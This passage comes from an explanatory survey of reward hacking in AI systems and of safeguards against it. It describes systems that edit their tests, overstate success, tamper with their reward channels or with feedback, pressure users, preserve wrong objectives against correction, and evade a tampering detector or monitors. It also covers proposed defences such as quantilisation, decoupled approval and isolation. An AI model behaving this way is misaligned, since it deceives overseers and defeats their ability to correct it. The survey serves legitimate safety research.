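According to Rogero, a later Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), found that learning to reward hack greatly increased other bad behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. The study supports the idea that cheating spreads to other behaviour, but "reward hacking" covers both literal goal satisfaction and reward hijacking, so the result does not show that the first leads to the second. Disrupting a monitor is similar to reward tampering, but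 the monitor may play no part in determining reward.

In Højmark and colleagues' study, two models became more responsive to graders after learning to edit their tests, which is further evidence that one kind of cheating can affect behaviour elsewhere. A model that had learned only to hijack its reward could plausibly go on to exploit loopholes in ordinary objectives, but none of these experiments tested this.

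### How good is the evidence?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examines 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to a loss of human control. Three of the six authors scored each study on whether it measures what it claims to measure, whether it covers all the important aspects of the property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. The paper rates the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it does not mean that reward hacking is unlikely.

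The rating rests on two studies. The experiment by Denison and colleagues received a cautionary score on all three questions because its series of tasks was artificial and tampering was rare. A 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues reported specification gaming in reasoning models. It did better on the first question, but the reviewers questioned its prompts, which varied little, and how precisely it defined the behaviour. They also noted that the two studies measured related but distinct things. In this report's terms, the review has roughly one study for each route.

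The reviewers say that the main uncertainty is whether models would behave this way under natural conditions, not whether they can. Newer evidence partly resolves this uncertainty. METR designed its tasks to be hard to cheat on, but o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated. Transluce, a research organisation that Rogero cites, examined records of real coding sessions and found agents overstating their success and weakening the checks on their work. In one collection, nearly 2 per cent of the records contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. The review does not cover most of this evidence because its search ended in August 2025 and it generally excluded blog posts.

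The newer evidence is less helpful on deliberate reward hijacking. METR's models received no reward for their scores, the self-grading models only had to write a number, and Metoyer's agents chose almost at random. None of these experiments tested whether an AI would take over its reward and then defend it against people, as Cohen expects of a patient and capable agent. The closest evidence comes from seven trials in which Anthropic's model tampered with its reward and then altered a file to hide it.

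## Safeguards that correct or limit the objective

When METR told o3 in several different ways not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. Rewording a prompt is the easiest way to correct an objective, and researchers have proposed more thorough methods. Some replace the faulty objective with one learned from people or inferred from what the designers wrote. Others limit how far the AI pursues an objective that will still have faults. These methods mainly address literal satisfaction. Some also make hijacking less likely, but a reward function that keeps learning from people can give the AI a new reason to attempt it.

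### How close an objective has to be

Designers would not need a perfect objective if a nearly correct one were safe to pursue. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a substitute, or *proxy*, for the true reward is safe in this sense. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the average proxy reward but lower the average true reward. They proved that if the agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two reward functions rates every policy the same.

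A made-up example for the cleaning robot shows why the condition is so strict.

| Policy | Score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the whole room | 10 | 10 |
| Vacuum only the middle | 6 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin: whole room or nothing | 5 | 5 |

The score ranks the first three policies in the right order, so a robot limited to those three can't raise its score by switching to a policy that is worse for the owner. Adding the coin toss makes this possible, because switching from it to vacuuming only the middle raises the score from 5 to 6 and lowers the value to the owner from 5 to 4. Any two reward functions that differ in how much better they rate one outcome than another will rank some random mixture differently.

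Skalse and colleagues also showed that useful unhackable proxies exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. Their main theorem means designers cannot be sure that every improvement in the score is an improvement for the owner, but it does not imply that an agent will do harm. In the table, for example, the policy with the highest score is still the one the owner likes best. The theorem also assumes that both reward functions are fixed, so it does not cover an agent that rewrites one of them.

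### Learning the reward from people

To write a better rule by hand, designers must think of the cupboard in advance. Leike and colleagues proposed *reward modelling* instead. A user judges the agent's behaviour, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the agent trains on those predictions.

In a common version, the user watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The reward model assigns a reward to each moment. If these add up to R_A in clip A and R_B in clip B, the model assumes that

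P(user prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If the rewards in clip A total 5 and those in clip B total 3, the model predicts that the user will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the user's choices. An owner who sees a clip of the robot pushing dirt into a cupboard can choose the other clip, even without having foreseen that behaviour.

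The method assumes that AI can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. The second assumption is doubtful if the owner sees only the floor after the robot has finished. For work that people cannot easily judge, Leike and colleagues suggest training AI assistants on simpler tasks to help people judge it. For example, a person judging an agent that writes fantasy novels might have assistants summarise the plot and check the grammar. The paper leaves open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one round of training to the next.

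A learned reward also has gaps. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. As training went on, the reward the model assigned rose, but the agent's game score plummeted. The agent literally satisfied the learned objective, because it found behaviour that the model scored too highly, without tampering with the model.

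The recommended remedy is *online feedback*, in which people keep judging the agent's behaviour while it trains, so they can notice an exploit and correct the reward model. Leike and colleagues cite successes with learned rewards in gridworlds, Atari games and simulated movement. These show that an agent need not exploit its reward model, though none involved an agent that could influence the people judging it.

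### Rewarding the means

Some errors would remain even with unlimited feedback. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, opens with an example in which an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case she would welcome a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that assumes she enjoys vegetables will serve her more of them.

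The formula for comparing clips can lead to the same mistake because it assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it, when they also care about where it leaves the agent. A clip that ends near the top of a ladder may look better than one that ends at the bottom, because the agent must climb the ladder to finish the level. The paper models this by adding the *value* of the clip's last state, which is the future reward the viewer expects from there. It then proves that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and these comparisons connect all the states, a reward model trained on unlimited data will equal this value plus a constant. The agent therefore earns reward for being in a promising position, even if it does nothing with that position.

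In the paper's three-state example, an agent passes through an intermediate state to reach a goal worth M points, which is followed by a long wait. The true reward is −1 point for each time step spent in the intermediate state. If the wait averages 1,000 time steps and M is greater than about 1.001, an agent trained on the learned reward will stay in the intermediate state forever. It then averages −1 point per time step, the worst possible result in the example.

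Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game and the flow of reward. The paper also imagines an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient would leave, so the therapist keeps producing short successes and never moves on to longer ones. In another imagined case, a user wants an AI to shut down, but it stays on because it earns reward for taking steps towards shutting down.

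The theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a more general result to future work. It predicts problems where the agent can seldom return to the real goal but can easily stay at a promising stage that is worth little in itself. Protecting the reward process would not help in any of these cases, because nobody has interfered with it and the people answered honestly.

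### When the reward keeps learning

Online feedback addresses the failure in the Atari experiment, but it also makes the agent's reward depend partly on people's future opinions. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 8 points a day for actually cleaning, and its reward model wrongly gives 10 for laying rugs over the dirt. If the designers freeze the model, the robot lays rugs and the error stays uncorrected. If the model keeps learning, the owner's complaints lower the reward for rugs.

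The robot could then spend a day persuading the owner that a floor covered in rugs is clean. It would give up the 8 points it could have earned that day but gain 2 more points every day afterwards, so it would come out ahead if it kept working for more than four days. The remedy for literal satisfaction has therefore given the robot a motive to tamper with feedback. A robot that plans only as far as the next update of its reward model would lack this motive, and some designs try to remove the motive altogether.

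*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable quantities such as profit, exam results or energy use. A neural network would combine these measurements according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent would pursue these measurements, while a second process adjusted the combination to satisfy the user, based on how satisfied they reported being.

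Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that a capable agent could exploit any such reward. Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, gives examples that belong to both routes:

- The agent forces the user to exercise constantly on pain of death, which really does raise the number of steps. This is literal satisfaction.
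- It takes the user's step counter and attaches it to a paint shaker, which is input tampering.
- If the user's feedback counts towards the reward, it forces the user to give good feedback, which is feedback tampering.

Silver had partly anticipated this in a podcast. He said that if a system made so many paperclips that people became distressed, their distress would change the combination of measurements and the system would pursue something else, though he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes compares the space of possible rewards to a 100-dimensional snake pit and replies that adjusting the combination does not help if every available combination leads to dangerous behaviour.

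Byrnes invites people to write down a reward function and promises to show how an AI could exploit it, but he does not prove that every combination is dangerous. Skalse and colleagues' theorem supports the weaker claim that if a combination ranks policies even slightly differently from the user, there will be some way to gain reward at the user's expense, though the harm might be no more than a slightly worse exercise plan.

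Silver's correction would work if the user noticed the problem in time and the agent could not prevent or distort the complaint. Byrnes accepts that developers can currently train an agent, watch what it does and fix the reward. He expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the fix and plan around it. He also limits his prediction to future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement, and thinks the apparent kindness of today's language models is some evidence in their favour. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens once the agent is more capable than the people correcting it.

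Under Silver and Sutton's division of labour, the agent still has a reason to influence people. An agent that pursues only the measurements gains nothing directly from a satisfied user, but if it plans beyond the next adjustment, it gains when the user comes to favour measurements that are easy to raise. For example, a fitness agent might persuade its user that steps matter and sleep does not.

### Treating the written rule as evidence

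A designer's rule can be useful even if it is wrong, because it shows what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the robot infers which true objectives would have led a reasonably competent designer to write that rule for those situations.

The method describes behaviour by a list of features, such as patches of dirt in the bin and metres travelled. A reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature. Let w̃ be the weights the designers wrote, M̃ the environment they wrote them for, and φ̃ the average features of a robot that follows w̃ in M̃. For every candidate w for the true weights, the robot calculates

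P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand, and w·φ̃ is how good the resulting behaviour would be if w were the truth. The number β is higher for designers who seldom make mistakes. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every rule the designers could have written, which shows whether the actual rule was a good choice or merely one of many that would have done as well.

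If the designers tested the robot only in rooms without cupboards, the amount of dirt in cupboards was zero under every rule. The weight on that feature therefore has no effect on the calculation, and the robot can't infer from the written rule whether hiding dirt is acceptable. A literal robot would hide dirt in cupboards because the rule doesn't forbid it, but this one remains as uncertain as it was before.

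Uncertainty alone may not change what the robot does. Suppose hiding ten patches earns 10 points under the written rule, while taking them to the bin earns 8 after a deduction for the longer trip. The robot assigns a 95 per cent chance to each hidden patch being worth +1 and a 5 per cent chance to it being worth −1. Hiding all ten is then worth 9 on average, so a robot that maximises the average still hides them in the cupboard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of candidate weights and choose the plan that does best under the worst of them. In the worst case, using the cupboard is worth −10 and using the bin still earns 8, so the robot goes to the bin.

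The test used a grid where the designers had planned for dirt paths and grass, but 5 per cent of the test map was lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a simple indicator for each kind of terrain. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements per cell and no lava indicator. Both this robot and one that took the reward literally did worse when the reward depended on a program that first sorted each cell into a known terrain. The program could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The first robot faced a harder inference because it had to find weights on the raw measurements that fitted behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

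In another test, which is closer to hijacking, two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree about some cells, and the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. A cleaning robot with a second dirt sensor might similarly discount a perfect score from a covered camera. But the robot in the test had not caused the disagreement, and the method would not help if the cleaning robot could cover both sensors.

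Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that plans for the worst avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask designers follow-up questions. They also warn that the method will fail if none of the candidate reward functions is close to the true one.

Treating observed reward as evidence of the true reward does not by itself prevent hijacking. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They analyse an agent that wants the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence of it. If the agent cannot learn which states give false readings, it settles in the state with the highest reading, which may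 be the shower. Only two states can give false readings in the environments they construct, but when 100 states are in doubt, the agent can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 point per step. This is a worst case, but it shows that an agent that wants the true reward still needs an independent source of evidence about it.

### Penalising side effects

Another approach is to charge the AI for changing things that nobody asked it to change. Amodei and colleagues discussed this in 2016, including the idea of comparing what happens when the AI acts with what would have happened had it stayed passive. In outline,

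penalised reward = task reward − λ × size of the side effects

where λ is the price of each unit of change. If pushing a vase off a table saves the robot 2 points of effort and the penalty is 5, it goes round the table.

An AI's impact is hard to measure, because a simple count of moved objects would treat a shifted chair like a broken vase. Alex Turner and co-authors proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which measures how much an action changes the AI's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Breaking the vase permanently prevents any goal that requires it, so the method penalises this more than moving a chair. It also penalises an AI for gaining power, because power would make many other goals easier to achieve.

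Choosing the size of the penalty is hard as well. In the earlier example, an AI splits ten units between x and y, starts with 2 of x and 8 of y, and is told to maximise x, although people would like 5 of each. If the penalty for each unit taken from y is less than 1, the AI still takes all 8, and if it is more than 1, the AI takes none. A penalty equal to λ times the square of the amount taken would stop it partway, but to get exactly 5 of each the designers would have to set λ to 1/6, which they could work out only if they already knew how much of y people wanted.

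The choice of comparison can also introduce new faults. If the penalty measures any difference from how the room looked at the start, the robot has a reason to stop people from rearranging the furniture. A penalty designed to prevent permanent damage might hardly discourage the robot from putting dirt in a cupboard, because that is a small change that anyone can reverse.

Side-effect penalties do little to prevent input tampering, because tampering can be as small and reversible as putting a cloth over a camera. An AI that writes a number directly to the memory cell that stores its reward replaces the whole reward, including the penalty. The penalty may still help after a limited hijacking. A robot that has covered one camera would still be penalized for large projects to defend the cloth, provided the penalty doesn't rely on that camera.

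### Choosing from good actions instead of the best

*Quantilisation* limits how hard the AI searches. The AI starts from a *base distribution*, such as the actions people usually take and how often they take them. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact rule. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, a quantiliser chooses it with probability

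- D(a)/q if its score is above the threshold
- whatever probability remains if it is at the threshold
- 0 if its score is below the threshold.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the threshold as the lowest score that at most a fraction q of the base distribution exceeds. A quantiliser therefore never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does.

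Suppose people cleaning a room sweep the dirt into a cupboard 1 per cent of the time (score 10), vacuum thoroughly 19 per cent of the time (score 9), vacuum quickly 50 per cent of the time (score 6) and wipe only near the door 30 per cent of the time (score 2). Each score equals the value to the owner, except that sweeping dirt into the cupboard is worth nothing.

| q | Chance of using the cupboard | Average score | Average value to the owner |
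|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies people) | 1% | 5.41 | 5.31 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 9.05 | 8.55 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.10 | 8.10 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 9.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10 | 0 |

With q at 0.2, the robot does much better than people and seldom hides dirt. Lowering q further raises the score, but the value to the owner collapses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that a designer who adjusts this setting will see performance appear to improve until it fails, possibly suddenly.

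The table also illustrates the method's guarantee. When people use the cupboard, the owner loses an average of 0.1 points that the score does not count. A quantiliser can multiply this hidden loss by at most 1/q. When q is 0.1, the loss therefore cannot exceed 1 point, and in the table it is exactly 1.

Carey shows that the guarantee requires a fixed limit on how much the score can understate an action's value. Without that limit, hidden benefits in some of people's actions could offset hidden harms in others and make the average look harmless. The quantiliser might then select only the harmful ones. Only copying people has guaranteed performance when there is no such limit.

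Carey also compared quantilisers with agents that maximised a faulty score and agents that copied human players. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned and fell over. Quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat copying only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gave quantilisers a guarantee. Carey notes that the trained systems only approximated true quantilisers.

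Small risks also add up. A robot with a 10 per cent chance of using the cupboard each day has a 96 per cent chance of using it at least once in 30 days. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and that their results depend heavily on choosing a good base distribution. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. It adds that a quantiliser that improves itself or builds another agent has no special reason to make the result a quantiliser. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantiliser will rarely hand decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution.

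Unlike a side-effect penalty, quantilisation can make hijacking rare even when the hijacking has little physical effect. If people cover the camera once in 10,000 attempts, a robot with q at 0.1 will do so at most once in 1,000 attempts. The robot will never write to the memory cell if people never do, however much reward it would gain.

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result without using human behaviour in their paper on corrupted rewards. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1 per cent of states give false readings, the best threshold is about 0.968. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are common, so at least 3.2 per cent of all states qualify. The chance of picking a state with a false reading is therefore at most 0.1/3.2, or about 3 per cent, and the agent scores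 at most about 0.06 points per step less than an agent that knows the true rewards.

This works only if false readings are much rarer than accurate high rewards. Choosing at random between *plans* would not be enough, because thousands of high-scoring plans might all lead to the same broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general agent that chooses between plans earning reward in different places, but say that it needs too much data and computation to be practical. Even the simple version has to visit every state before it chooses. This is harmless in a small grid, but in a real house it would include trying the shower, the cupboard and the cloth.

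## Safeguards that protect the reward process

Quantilisation makes a cleaning robot less likely to cover its camera, but covering the camera would still raise its score. Designers can protect the reward process more directly by removing the opportunity to tamper, for example by locking the camera behind glass. They can instead remove the motive by building a robot that gains nothing from a false picture, so that it leaves the camera alone even with a cloth in reach.

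### Keeping the agent away from the scorer

Isolation already protects the reward process in many systems. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that a simulated game usually delivers reward through a channel that nothing in the game can affect, and that robots often work far from the computers that calculate their rewards. Developers can also train an agent entirely on data collected earlier, which it can no longer influence. In practice they will probably alternate between collecting data and training, and each round gives the agent another chance to influence the data.

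Isolation is hardest when the agent's task involves the people or systems that score it. A robot that stacks blocks never needs to touch the computer that scores it, but an assistant has to talk to the user who rates it. Isolation is also harder when each action can do more. A robot that chooses one motor movement at a time might need thousands of movements to reach the scoring computer, whereas an agent that sends commands to other programs might need only one command.

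*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined six standard isolation mechanisms, each used alone, against seven conditions that a trustworthy test score for a language-model agent has to meet. Running the scorer in a separate environment from the agent removed most of the exposure under four of the conditions. None of the six mechanisms helped when the system treated a failure as a pass, or when the criterion for success was too weak to show that the agent had done the task.

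Containing an agent does not by itself isolate its scorer, since a coding agent sealed in a container with its own tests cannot reach the internet but can still edit the tests. OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most of the measures in it concern containment. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and had begun to require stronger barriers around any work that runs model-written code. It had also designed its network controls so that breaking into one part would not by itself give access to the internet.

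OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The statement describes what OpenAI had done or started, but includes no measurements of how well the monitoring works.

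Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation can keep up with more capable agents. The mechanism for judging whether an agent has completed a real-world task is complicated, so the agent has many places to interfere, and they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. OpenAI is more hopeful. It expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so defences would improve along with the agents. Neither side has proved its case, but if OpenAI is right, developers will also have to trust the defending models, which will have reward processes of their own.

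### Judging the future by the present reward function

A standard agent can gain by changing its reward function because the new function will score everything it does afterwards. In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own program, proposed a remedy that Everitt and colleagues call *current-reward-function optimisation*. The agent predicts how the world will turn out under each plan, and scores those predictions with the reward function it has now. At time k, a standard agent maximises

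R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

whereas the redesigned agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

where S is the state of the world and Θ the settings of the reward function. Suppose the cleaning robot considers editing its counting program so that every picture scores 0. It predicts a floor with ten patches of dirt, and its present program scores that floor at −10, so the edit gains it nothing.

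The reward function may still change, perhaps because people correct it. The agent will then pursue a different goal, which could undo its earlier work. Designers can build the agent either to account for such changes when it plans or to ignore them.

The rocks-and-diamonds grid shows how much this choice matters. Its reward function starts out wrong, giving +1 for each of two rocks and −1 for the diamond, and a visit to the user corrects it. The table gives the reward per time step, derived from the grid's rules, that each agent would expect from three plans once the objects are in place.

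| Plan | Standard agent | Current function, planning around changes | Current function, ignoring changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user and receive the correction | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Avoid the user | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoid the user and flip the diamond switch | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The agent that plans with changes to its reward function in mind predicts that it would collect the diamond after a correction, which its current function scores at −1. It also predicts that flipping the diamond switch would lead it to collect everything, for a score of 2 − 1 = 1. It therefore leaves the switches alone and walks around the user, a detour that itself counts as tampering. It then gathers rocks, which earns −2 per step by the intended measure. This design removes the agent's incentive to install a new reward function, but also gives it an incentive to preserve a wrong one.

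The agent that ignores changes assumes it will keep collecting rocks whatever happens to the settings. It therefore rates all three plans equally apart from the time they take, and chooses the shortest route, which in this grid crosses the user's cell. The agent receives the correction, judges its next plans by the corrected function, and gathers the diamond as intended.

This success depends on a false forecast, since the agent expected 2 per step and gets 1. It also depends on where the user stands. The agent neither resists nor seeks correction, so it would presumably have gathered rocks if the user had been in a far corner. It would be equally indifferent to stepping on a switch in its path. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two versions depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let people change it.

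Both versions need a *private* reward function, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, not its own future settings. The agent that plans around changes also needs a reward function that carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

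Designers may get one version without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some forms of SARSA, a method that values an action by what the agent actually does next, may naturally account for changes when planning. They suggest that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best available action will follow, may naturally ignore them.

### Learning that the agent cannot steer

An agent that ignores future corrections cannot prepare for them. It may spend a long time moving rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out when the user changes the settings. *Uninfluenceable learning* lets the agent expect corrections without gaining from influencing their content. The agent learns its objective from people, but the learning process is designed so that none of its actions change what it should expect to learn on average.

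One safeguard is to have the agent pursue the intended reward function directly and treat everything people tell it as evidence about that function. Suppose a robot can earn 8 points by cleaning a room. Laying rugs over the dirt is worth 10 points if the owner would accept that and 0 if not, and the robot thinks the two are equally likely. If it cannot ask, it should clean, because rugs are worth only 5 points on average. If it can ask and get an honest answer, it will earn 10 points half the time and 8 the other half, an average of 9. Bullying the owner into saying yes would gain it nothing, because it knows that a forced answer is not evidence of what the owner wants.

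In the grid, an agent of this kind that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers the diamond. If the grid also contained an unreliable source of corrections, the agent would ignore it.

This design needs much the same three assumptions as the agent that plans around changes, but about the information people provide instead of the reward function. It also needs a correct account of how people's words and actions relate to what they want. The designers have to supply this account, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn the account from experience. If the account treats people as roughly rational, the agent will misread feedback it has already corrupted. A mistaken account may also lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction.

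Another safeguard is the counterfactual design, in which the agent follows the reward function that a fixed, safe policy would have produced. In the grid, once the agent has explored enough to know how the user makes corrections, it can work out that going to the user and staying there would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. The designers no longer have to explain how people's behaviour reflects their wishes, but the agent has to learn how people would have behaved in situations that never arose. This works only if people respond the same way in the real and imagined cases.

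Both approaches can require a lot of computation, and both give the agent a motive to seek information. This motive is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate a user. They suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with indifference to changes in the learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could then replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

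### Rewards based on what the agent believes

These designs protect the reward function but not necessarily its inputs. A robot with a perfect counting program could still hang a cloth over the camera. Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than its latest observation. An agent that plans with a world model keeps an internal summary of what it has seen and done, and uses it to predict what it will see next. After hanging the cloth, the robot needs to remember the dirt to predict what the camera will show when somebody takes the cloth down, so a reward function that reads this summary would still count ten patches.

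In the second version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, but the view starts clear and clears again after the agent adds a fifth fake. Tracking the real diamond therefore helps a model trained to predict future views. Everitt and colleagues conclude that there exists a belief-based reward function that would encourage the agent to do the task, but this does not show how to build one.

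The design needs observations that sometimes reveal the truth. If the agent were permanently inside a delusion box that nothing could contradict, accurate beliefs about the outside world would no longer help it predict anything.

The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose 90 per cent confidence that the floor is clean is encoded as (0.9, 0.1) in one model and as (0.1, 0.9) in a new model after further training. A reward function that still uses the old order will reward the robot for believing that the floor is dirty. An agent that anticipates this problem may try to prevent changes to its predictive model. An agent that ignores future changes has no such motive, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model is private. However, the reward function may still misinterpret some of its beliefs, and the agent could exploit those errors.

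Everitt and colleagues also consider rewards based on the complete record of the agent's observations and actions. In the grid, designers could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, one step right and then stops. This prevents tampering, but designers who know the right moves in advance could program them directly.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) applies a similar idea to training a network to care for others. Its tampering cases involve a falsified report and a hidden observation. The training measure depends on the actual state of the person receiving care, so a false report does not count as good care. A theorem gives the share of the reward that can be based on reports without the method failing. The result applies to a small, finite world, and the paper leaves open whether a large model forms the description of people's needs that the method requires.

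### Approval for an action not taken

*Decoupled approval* is easier to add to ordinary training. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from an agent that proposes each action to a supervisor and waits for a score before acting. An action that tampered with the scoring could not improve its own score, because the supervisor would have scored it beforehand. Waiting for a person at every step is impractical, so the paper's agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. Training then uses that score to make the scored action more or less likely.

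Suppose a robot can either clean, which deserves an approval score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the robot receives. It currently chooses each half the time.

| Average score used in training | Cleaning | Pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| True approval | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary approval, for the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |
| Decoupled approval, if the button raises only scores for pressing it | 1 | 5 |

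With decoupling, the robot presses the button half the time whichever action it asks about. Both averages therefore rise by 5, and cleaning keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that if corruption adds the same amount to the feedback on every possible action, decoupling makes the average training update the same as it would have been without corruption.

The last row shows what happens when that assumption fails. For example, an agent might persuade its supervisor that such persuasion is always right, which raises the score only for persuasion. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suggest that the method may still work if such actions are rare. In the example, if the robot pressed the button only 5 per cent of the time, pressing it would get an average score of 0.5, still below the 1 for cleaning.

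The method also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate. Because the agent is trained only on the immediate score, the supervisor has to consider an action's long-term consequences when scoring it. Decoupling makes this harder, since the supervisor has to imagine the results of an action that the agent may never take.

### Tests in learning systems

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, to test designs like these. It stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, pick up or throw. Depending on which block it moves, the agent falsifies either the next reading or every later one. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then unlocks a door to reach a large apple worth 10. Reaching the large apple ends the episode.

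Uesato and colleagues trained several agents in this world, most of them for about 100 million steps. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored reward ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
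| Approval for the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval for the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The 6 per cent for the secure reward presumably comes from accidental knocks, because that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than the secure-reward agent. However, most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning appeared when agents began to learn from immediate approval, before decoupling was added. Agents trained on immediate approval alone did not seek out the blocks, but they picked one up when they passed close to it.

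The penalty for detected tampering plainly did not solve the problem. The detector had caught essentially every case of tampering by an earlier standard agent, but an agent trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. The gap between 78 and 84 per cent means little, since standard agents varied by about 20 points between training runs. The result also bears on OpenAI's statement that it trains models not to exploit weaknesses in graders and oversight. Such training may remove the behaviour, or it may teach a model to avoid only the forms of it that the training can detect.

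These experiments gave decoupled approval a considerable advantage. The approval scores came from a network that had learned the task from a secure reward, so the supervisor was nearly expert. Real people also could not supply anything like 100 million judgements. In addition, the researchers used only two training runs for most agents.

*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which introduced the Camera Dropbox grid, tests a related method on language models. The agent trains only on the reward for its current step, and that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Unlike decoupled approval, this method scores the action the agent takes.

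In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but overly easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. A version trained to be short-sighted earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests, because its test-writing step was not rewarded for making the later step easier. In another experiment, Camera Dropbox, the fully short-sighted agent left the camera alone, while agents trained to look further ahead learned to block it.

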